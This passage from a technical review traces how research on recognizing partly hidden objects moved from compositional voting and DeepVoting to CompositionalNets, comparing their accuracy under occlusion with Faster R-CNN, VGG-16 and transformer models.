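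With the correct size, reducing the number of supporters from 45 to 30 lowered the score by 1.0 point, reducing it to 20 lowered the score by 3.3, and reducing it to 10 lowered it by 7.8. Increasing the number to 60 raised the score by only 0.4. Reducing the search radius from 120 to 56 pixels lowered the score by 4.5 points, even though most of a typical part lies within the smaller radius. So much of the useful evidence for a part comes from outside it.

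### DeepVoting

Compositional voting requires choosing many settings by hand, such as $\beta$ and the number of supporters. In *DeepVoting*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2017) rebuilt it as two extra layers on top of pool-4 and trained the weights of both layers together.

The first layer detects visual concepts, using 256 units much like those Wang and colleagues proposed in 2017. Each is a 1×1 filter that covers a single pool-4 position. Negative results become zero, as in an ordinary CNN layer. During training, a step called dropout discards a random half of the concept responses, so the network has to learn to find parts from incomplete evidence, even though the training images contain no occluded vehicles.

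The second layer does the voting. For each part it has a filter covering 15×15 positions and all 256 concepts, so 57,600 weights determine how much each concept at each offset contributes. The output is a map of scores for each part. Training compares this map, $z$, with a map $l$ of the annotated positions, slightly blurred, using the Dice coefficient:

$$D = \frac{2\sum z\,l}{\sum (z^2 + l^2)}$$

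The sums run over all positions, and $D$ reaches 1 when the two maps are identical. A part occupies only a few positions, so a network that predicted background everywhere would score well on a count of correct positions, but its Dice coefficient would be 0. A final step adjusts the position and size of a standard 100×100-pixel box around each peak.

In the rebuilt version, the weights in the voting layer can be negative, so the presence of a concept can count against a part. Compositional voting never allowed this. An absent concept still contributes nothing, but an occluder that triggers the wrong concept could lower a part's score.

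DeepVoting learns its concepts from labelled parts, whereas the earlier ones came from clustering without labels. Used individually, DeepVoting's concepts detect parts about as well as the K-means clusters, with an mAP of 30.4 compared with 28.0, and Zhang and colleagues found their most strongly matching patches easy to interpret. But they are not evidence of what VGG-16 learns from object names alone, because the training labels specified which parts to detect.

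### Explaining a detection

A part's score is a weighted sum of concept responses, so one can list the concepts that contributed most to it. In one example, a bird completely hides a car's licence plate. The largest contribution to the plate's score, 0.020, comes from a concept for the right side of the windscreen, six grid positions (96 pixels) above the plate. The next two, 0.012 and 0.007, come from concepts below the plate and to its upper left. For a headlight in another example, the largest contribution is 0.393, from a concept at the headlight's own position. The evidence for the hidden plate is therefore much weaker and more distant than the evidence for the headlight.

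These lists are more reliable than a separate explanation produced afterwards because they consist of the numbers the network adds up. However, they cover only the last steps and don't explain why VGG-16's filters responded to a patch as they did. Zhang and colleagues also showed only the three largest contributions in each example, although many more concepts may vote.

### The comparison with Faster R-CNN

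The table gives the mean mAP over the six vehicle classes, on a scale from 0 to 100. DeepVoting+ is a version of DeepVoting trained on whole photographs instead of crops, so it can also learn from an object's surroundings.

| Method | Source | No occlusion | 20–40% hidden | 40–60% hidden | 60–80% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional voting | Wang and colleagues, conference paper | 53.1 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 20.1 |
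| Faster R-CNN | Wang and colleagues, conference paper | 58.0 | 37.6 | 28.2 | 19.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | Wang and colleagues, 2017 article | 55.5 | 35.0 | 26.2 | 18.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | Zhang and colleagues | 73.6 | 48.3 | 35.0 | 23.0 |
| DeepVoting | Zhang and colleagues | 72.0 | 53.7 | 42.6 | 31.6 |
| DeepVoting+ | Zhang and colleagues | 74.0 | 58.0 | 46.9 | 35.2 |

In the conference paper, compositional voting beat Faster R-CNN under occlusion by only 0.4 to 0.9 points. The 2017 article reports the same scores for voting but lower ones for Faster R-CNN, which increases the lead to between 2 and 3 points. It does not explain why the Faster R-CNN scores differ. Because the baseline varies this much between two papers from the same group, a lead of less than a point is not firm evidence that voting is better.

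The averages also depend heavily on bicycles. At the heaviest level of occlusion in the conference paper, voting scored 54.3 on bicycles and Faster R-CNN scored 37.7. Without bicycles, Faster R-CNN has the higher average at all three levels. Voting did worse on aeroplanes and buses at every level, and on heavily occluded buses it scored 9.5 compared with 21.4 for Faster R-CNN. Errors in estimating size may explain some of the losses on aeroplanes, because supplying the correct size raised the unoccluded score by 10.5 points. They are less likely to explain the losses on buses, where the gain was only 2.2 points.

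Zhang and colleagues then trained a much stronger Faster R-CNN on whole photographs. The conference paper's version had been trained on vehicles cropped from their backgrounds, so its training images showed little variation in vehicle size and none of the surroundings. The new version overtook compositional voting, beating it by 20.5 points on unoccluded vehicles and by 10.3, 6.4 and 2.9 points at the three levels of occlusion.

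DeepVoting trailed the stronger Faster R-CNN by 1.6 points without occlusion, but led by 5.4, 7.6 and 8.6 points as occlusion increased, and it led in all six classes at every level of occlusion. The fairest comparison is between DeepVoting+ and Faster R-CNN, because both learn from whole photographs, and there the lead under occlusion grew to between 9.7 and 12.2 points. DeepVoting is helped by a separate network that estimates the vehicle's size, usually to within 10%, but this can't account for most of its improvement over compositional voting. When both methods were given the correct size, DeepVoting scored 74.5 on unoccluded vehicles and compositional voting scored 59.8.

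Zhang and colleagues also checked where Faster R-CNN goes wrong. The share of true parts covered by its proposed boxes fell from 99.3% without occlusion to 92.7% at the heaviest level. But adding the correct boxes to the proposals raised the score at that level only from 23.0 to 24.2, so most of the loss comes from classifying the contents of boxes rather than from missing boxes. This fits the case for voting, since a classifier that concentrates on the contents of a box has little evidence of the part when another object fills the box.

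### How far the result extends

DeepVoting's advantage over Faster R-CNN shrinks when training images are scarce. *Semantic Part Detection via Matching* (2018), a later paper from Yuille's group, tested both methods on saloon cars with only 16, 32 or 64 training images. Under occlusion, DeepVoting led by between 0.2 and 3.4 points, compared with 7 to 9 points for cars in the original experiment. Without occlusion, it trailed Faster R-CNN with 32 or 64 images.

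The same paper showed a weakness in voting by fixed offsets, because the actual offsets change when the camera moves. The researchers trained on cars photographed at ground level and tested on cars photographed from higher up. With 64 training images, DeepVoting scored 33.8 and Faster R-CNN 19.9, but with 16 images, DeepVoting fell to 8.6 and Faster R-CNN to 16.0. A third method, which transferred the parts onto a three-dimensional model of a car, scored between 45 and 47 regardless of the number of training images.

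The artificial occluders are another limitation, because real occluders tend to be things one would expect near a vehicle, such as a lamp post or another car, and they share its lighting. Kassaw and colleagues criticised a later test set based on VehicleOcclusion for its "highly unrealistic objects and scenarios" and questioned whether such images represent real occlusion well. Pasting objects onto the vehicle also leaves much of the background intact, which suits DeepVoting+. At the heaviest level of occlusion, its largest gains over DeepVoting were on buses and trains, at 9.7 and 8.9 points, and some of the improvement may come from roads and railway tracks. A bus in a jungle would be a harder test and closer to the problem of the monkey with the guitar.

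## From visual concepts to CompositionalNets

Compositional voting and DeepVoting detect parts, so somebody has to mark those parts in the training photographs. CompositionalNets, which Yuille's group introduced in 2020, classify whole objects and need only the object's name as a label for each photograph. They grew out of two ideas that Wang and colleagues sketched in the 2017 article: a new way of clustering feature vectors and a compact code for the concepts at each position.

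### Two ideas from 2017

The new clustering method replaces K-means with a mixture of von Mises–Fisher (vMF) distributions. A vMF distribution is a bell-shaped probability on the surface of a sphere, highest in one central direction. If a feature vector $\mathbf{f}_p$ and the centre of concept $v$ both have length 1, and $\theta_v$ is the angle between them, the probability is

$$P(\mathbf{f}_p \mid v) = \frac{e^{\eta\cos\theta_v}}{Z(\eta)}$$

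The cosine is simply the dot product of the two vectors, $\eta$ sets how fast the probability falls as the angle grows, and $Z(\eta)$ makes the total equal 1. K-means gives each vector to one centre, but the mixture divides it among all of them:

$$q_v = \frac{e^{\eta\cos\theta_v}}{\sum_u e^{\eta\cos\theta_u}}$$

In the earlier two-filter example, the patch (0.6, 0.8) was slightly closer to one centre than to the other. K-means would assign it entirely to the closer one. With $\eta = 30$ and both centres scaled to length 1, the mixture assigns 63% of it to one and 37% to the other.

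The formula for $q_v$ is the softmax, a standard operation in neural networks, so the extra units described earlier can learn the clusters inside the network. Wang and colleagues got similar concepts this way. But when they trained the concepts and the rest of the network together, they risked a collapse to a trivial solution. For example, if every patch had the same feature vector, the vectors would cluster perfectly but carry no information.

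The compact code has a 1 for each concept that fires at the 0.7 threshold and a 0 for the rest. About 200 binary digits, most of them 0, replace 512 responses. This makes a probability model of an object much easier to build, because the model only has to store how often each concept fires at each position.

Wang and colleagues expected such codes to help with learning from very few examples. In *Few-shot Learning by Exploiting Visual Concepts within CNNs* (2017), the group learned visual concepts from at most a tenth as many images as before. Two simple models built on these concepts performed about as well as the best specialised methods of the time.

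### The 2019 dictionary model

In *Combining Compositional Models and Deep Networks For Robust Object Classification under Occlusion*, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2019) turned the binary code into an object classifier. They clustered pool-4 vectors with K-means to build a dictionary of 600 parts, 50 for each of 12 object classes. A part counts as present at a position if the cosine between its centre and the feature vector there exceeds 0.45. This threshold is looser than the 2017 one and leaves at least one part active at every position.

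For each class $y$, the model stores the probability $\alpha_{p,k,y}$ that part $k$ is present at position $p$. To get the probability of the whole map of parts $B$, one multiplies $\alpha_{p,k,y}$ for every part that is present by $1-\alpha_{p,k,y}$ for every part that is absent:

$$p(B \mid y) = \prod_{\text{present}} \alpha_{p,k,y} \times \prod_{\text{absent}} (1-\alpha_{p,k,y})$$

A tyre is likely to appear near the bottom corners of a car seen from the side, but not in the same places when the car faces the camera. The algorithm therefore learns four versions of the model for each class by grouping training images with similar maps of parts. For buses, the groups roughly matched different viewpoints.

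The researchers added an occluder model, which records how often each part appears in background images, regardless of position. At each position, either the object model or the occluder model accounts for the parts present. When white boxes hid 60–80% of the vehicle, adding the occluder model raised accuracy from 26.1% to 70.2%.

The dictionary model classified 92.1% of unoccluded vehicles correctly, compared with 98.6% for VGG-16 (99.2% in the group's next paper). When pasted objects hid 60–80% of the vehicle, the dictionary model scored 87.1% and VGG-16 scored 42.7%. Kortylewski and colleagues therefore used the dictionary model as a fallback when VGG-16's answer had a probability of 0.6 or less. The combination scored 98.3% without occlusion and 87.2% under heavy occlusion by objects. Five human volunteers averaged 98.3% at the heaviest level of occlusion.

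The comparison somewhat favors the dictionary model. The researchers fitted a separate background model for each of the four types of occluder in the test, so the model had some advance information about them. The VGG-16 score is also unusually low; the group's next paper reports 62.2% for VGG-16 in the same condition, which reduces the lead from 44 points to 25.

### How a CompositionalNet classifies an image

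The fallback arrangement keeps two separate classifiers, and the binary code makes it hard to train them as one. A slight change to a weight usually leaves every 0 and 1 unchanged, so the training algorithm has no information about which way to adjust the weight. Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, returned to vMF distributions, which keep the strength of each match. They replaced the last three layers of VGG-16, which turn its features into class scores, with a compositional model.

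The new part of the network first compares each feature vector with a set of vMF kernels $\mu_k$, which play the role of visual concepts:

$$l_{p,k} = \frac{\exp(\sigma\,\mu_k\cdot\mathbf{f}_p)}{Z(\sigma)}$$

The researchers fixed $\sigma$ at 30, so a vector with a cosine of 0.9 to a kernel scores about 400 times as high as one with a cosine of 0.7. For each class and viewpoint, the network then calculates how well the object model explains each position:

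$$E_p = \sum_k \alpha_{p,k}\,l_{p,k}$$

The coefficients $\alpha_{p,k}$ at each position add up to 1 and describe which kernels to expect there. Five occluder models, learned from natural images without any of the target objects, provide the alternative explanation:

$$O_p = \max_n \sum_k \beta_{n,k}\,l_{p,k}$$

Their coefficients $\beta_{n,k}$ do not depend on position, because an occluder can be anywhere. The better explanation wins at each position, and the score is

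$$s = \sum_p \log\max(E_p, O_p)$$

The paper prints the score without a logarithm, but the score should include one because the paper's probability for the whole image is a product over positions. The model chooses the class and viewpoint with the highest score, and the positions where the occluder model scored higher form a map of the hidden parts.

Suppose there are only two kernels, one for tyres and one for plain surfaces. At a position where a tyre should appear, the car model's coefficients are 0.8 and 0.2, and the occluder model's are 0.1 and 0.9. If the tyre is visible and the kernels score 10 and 0.1, $E_p$ is 8.02 and $O_p$ is 1.09, so the car model fits better. If a tabletop covers the tyre and the scores swap, $E_p$ is 2.08 and $O_p$ is 9.01, so the occluder model fits better.

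Clustering initializes the kernels and coefficients, and training then adjusts them together. One term of the training objective penalizes classification errors, another moves the kernels closer to the feature vectors, and a third fits the coefficients to the positions that the network classifies as unoccluded.

The last two terms are essential. Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, a longer article with the same main title, tested them on a version built on ResNeXt, a newer convolutional network. Before joint training, the model averaged 87.0% over all levels of occlusion. Training for classification alone raised its score on unoccluded vehicles but lowered the average to 84.4%, close to the 83.4% of an ordinary ResNeXt. Training with all three terms raised the average to 94.1%. Explicit parts and occluders in the architecture are therefore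 not enough, because training can turn the model into an ordinary classifier.

In these later experiments, the researchers also left the original network's weights unchanged, because training them made little difference. Keeping them fixed prevents the collapse that Wang and colleagues warned about, in which all the feature vectors become identical.

### The link to compositional voting

Choosing the better of two explanations amounts to ignoring negative evidence, as compositional voting does. The larger of $\log E_p$ and $\log O_p$ equals $\log O_p$ plus whatever $\log E_p$ adds to it, if anything, so

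$$\sum_p \log\max(E_p,O_p) = \sum_p \log O_p + \sum_p \max\!\left(0,\ \log\frac{E_p}{O_p}\right)$$

The occluder models are the same for every class, so the first sum on the right does not affect which class scores highest. That depends only on the second sum, which has the same form as the total in compositional voting, where negative log-likelihood ratios are set to zero before the ratios are added up. In the example, the visible tyre adds 2.00 to the car's score, and the covered tyre adds 0 instead of subtracting 1.47.

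This simplified derivation leaves out the occlusion prior, a fixed probability that any position is hidden. Including the prior adds the same constant to every log ratio before clipping, which changes how much evidence a position needs in order to count.

Kortylewski and colleagues also describe the model as a "part-based voting mechanism", although the votes are now for a whole object. The model still has the main drawback of voting, because its occluder model may treat a wheel that is clearly missing as merely hidden.

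### Accuracy under occlusion

The table gives the percentage of vehicles each model classified correctly after training only on unoccluded images. The artificial occluders were pasted objects and boxes filled with noise, texture or white. The overall mean covers 12 occluded conditions and the unoccluded one.

| Model | No occlusion | 60–80% hidden by objects | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.2 | 62.2 | 83.6 |
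| Dictionary model | 92.1 | 87.1 | 87.1 |
| CompositionalNet, pool-4 | 97.4 | 88.1 | 92.2 |
| CompositionalNet, pool-5 | 99.3 | 72.8 | 93.0 |
| CompositionalNet, both layers | 99.3 | 88.4 | 95.4 |

Averaged over only the occluded conditions, VGG-16 scores 82.3% and the CompositionalNet that uses both layers scores about 95%. Under heavy occlusion by objects, this network is only 1.3 points better than the dictionary model. Its main achievement is matching VGG-16 on unoccluded vehicles while remaining robust to occlusion, so the fallback is no longer needed.

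Kortylewski and colleagues also tested the models on real occlusion, using vehicles cropped from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. After training on PASCAL3D+, VGG-16 correctly classified 60.3% of the vehicles that were 60–80% hidden, and the CompositionalNet correctly classified 79.5%. There were only 73 such images, so these percentages correspond to 44 and 58 correct answers. The percentages are therefore imprecise, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

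### Training on occluded images

The work on voting left open whether an ordinary network could learn to handle occlusion from examples, and these experiments also begin to answer that question. In 2019 the group trained VGG-16 on handwritten digits with occluders only in the right half of the image. With 20–40% of the digit hidden, it scored about 97% when the test occluders were on the right but 72–76% when they were on the left. Falling back on the dictionary model raised the left-hand scores to 82–83%. Training on a biased sample of occlusions therefore helped mostly with similar occlusions, as Yuille's group had argued.

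More varied training examples helped VGG-16 much more. In 2020 the researchers pasted all four types of artificial occluder onto COCO training images and tested the models on real occlusion. The table gives the number of correct answers on the 73 most heavily occluded vehicles.

| Training images | VGG-16 | CompositionalNet, both layers |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL3D+, unoccluded | 44 (60.3%) | 58 (79.5%) |
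| COCO, unoccluded | 46 (63.0%) | 63 (86.3%) |
| COCO with artificial occluders | 59 (80.8%) | 66 (90.4%) |

Training with artificial occluders reduced the gap between the ordinary network and the CompositionalNet from 17 images to seven. With ResNeXt in place of VGG-16, the ordinary network classified 65 images correctly and its CompositionalNet version 67, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. CompositionalNets still have the advantage of needing no occluded examples, but the case that ordinary networks cannot learn from such examples is much weaker than it looked in 2017.

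### What the kernels represent

CompositionalNets still use clusters of feature vectors as parts, but the parts no longer need names, because the network learns their arrangement directly from the class labels. All classes also share one set of kernels, whereas the 2015 work used a separate dictionary for each class.

However, training tunes the kernels for classification, so they no longer reflect only what VGG-16 had learned beforehand. Kortylewski and colleagues examined them with Network Dissection, which compares units with labelled image regions. Compared with the original filters, more of the kernels matched vehicle parts such as doors, and fewer matched unrelated parts. Joint training then reduced the number of kernels that duplicated one another. These results support interpreting the kernels as part detectors, although a model trained on vehicles would be expected to concentrate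 on vehicle parts.

Experiments with ImageNet categories tested whether the approach works beyond vehicles. With 100 classes, a CompositionalNet built on ResNeXt scored 94.2% without occlusion and 16.0% with 60–80% of the object hidden. An ordinary ResNeXt trained on images with patches masked out scored 97.1% and 10.5%. The CompositionalNet was more robust, but both misclassified most of the heavily occluded objects.

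### Detecting whole objects

To detect objects in uncropped photographs, the group extended the voting to the object's centre and two opposite corners of its bounding box. They also modelled the object and its surroundings separately. A weight controls how much the surroundings count, so the network can use the sky as evidence for an aeroplane without relying on it too heavily.

On COCO images of vehicles that were 60–80% hidden, Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 24.6 (out of 100), or 45.6 after training with pasted occluders. A CompositionalNet that gave the object and its surroundings equal weight scored 40.4. Reducing the weight of the surroundings to 0.2 raised its score to 59.6, and ignoring them gave 54.4. Some context helps, but relying on it too much causes false detections, similar to the mistakes in the pictures of the monkey with a guitar.

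### Occlusion in later research

Yuille and Kortylewski continued to use vMF kernels after 2020. *A Bayesian Approach to OOD Robustness in Image Classification* (Kaushik, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2024) applies them to images that differ from the training data in other ways, such as real photographs for a model trained on synthetic ones. Some kernels are similar in both kinds of image and others are not. The method learns an intermediate set of kernels, then trains the classifier with labels only from the original kind of image. It performed well even when objects in the new images were occluded.

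An independent test was much less favourable to CompositionalNets. Kassaw and colleagues trained each model on unoccluded images, then tested it on images of real occlusion taken from videos, covering 23 classes that include many animals. The models included transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how much each patch should draw on the others. The table gives the percentage of images that four of the models classified correctly. The best was Swin, a transformer, trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images.

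| Model | No occlusion | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompositionalNet | 66.7 | 50.8 | 32.1 |
| VGG-16 | 75.5 | 60.9 | 43.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 81.1 | 66.5 | 49.6 |
| Swin with Mixup | 89.4 | 76.0 | 59.7 |

CompositionalNet performed worst at every level of occlusion. Every model lost 29 to 35 points from no occlusion to the heaviest level, and CompositionalNet lost the most. Kassaw and colleagues suggested that the greater variety of scenes and classes explains the contrast with the earlier results. The animals may be part of the problem, since four arrangements of parts per class can describe a car much better than a cat. This explanation fits CompositionalNet's poor performance even on unoccluded images.

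On a smaller set of images with more than half the object hidden, people scored 80.0% and Swin with Mixup 77.2%. The difference was larger for occluders with many small openings, such as fences and leaves. The models generally ranked in much the same order with artificial occluders as with real ones, so tests with pasted objects are useful even though they look unrealistic. One exception was the original Vision Transformer, which came eighth of 14 under moderate real occlusion but last with every artificial type.

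Research from 2026 also finds transformers more robust than CNNs, but with limits. *OASIC* (2026) describes their robustness as largely incidental and notes that they do worse when occlusion is strong or structured. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026), King, Aminoff and Leeds covered half of each object with stripes. People matched objects less accurately when the stripes had the colours of the surrounding scene (85.5%) than when they were black (87.4%). Most transformers showed a similar pattern, but older CNNs did worst with black stripes. Two models with similar average scores under occlusion may therefore fail on different images.

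Heavy occlusion remains difficult even for recent models trained to handle it. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) tests a method for estimating an object's orientation on PASCAL3D+ images, at the same three levels of occlusion that Yuille's group used. The method was trained on images partly covered by random patches. It performed best among the methods compared when 20–40% of the object was hidden and came within half a point of the best at 40–60%, but it fell behind at 60–80%.
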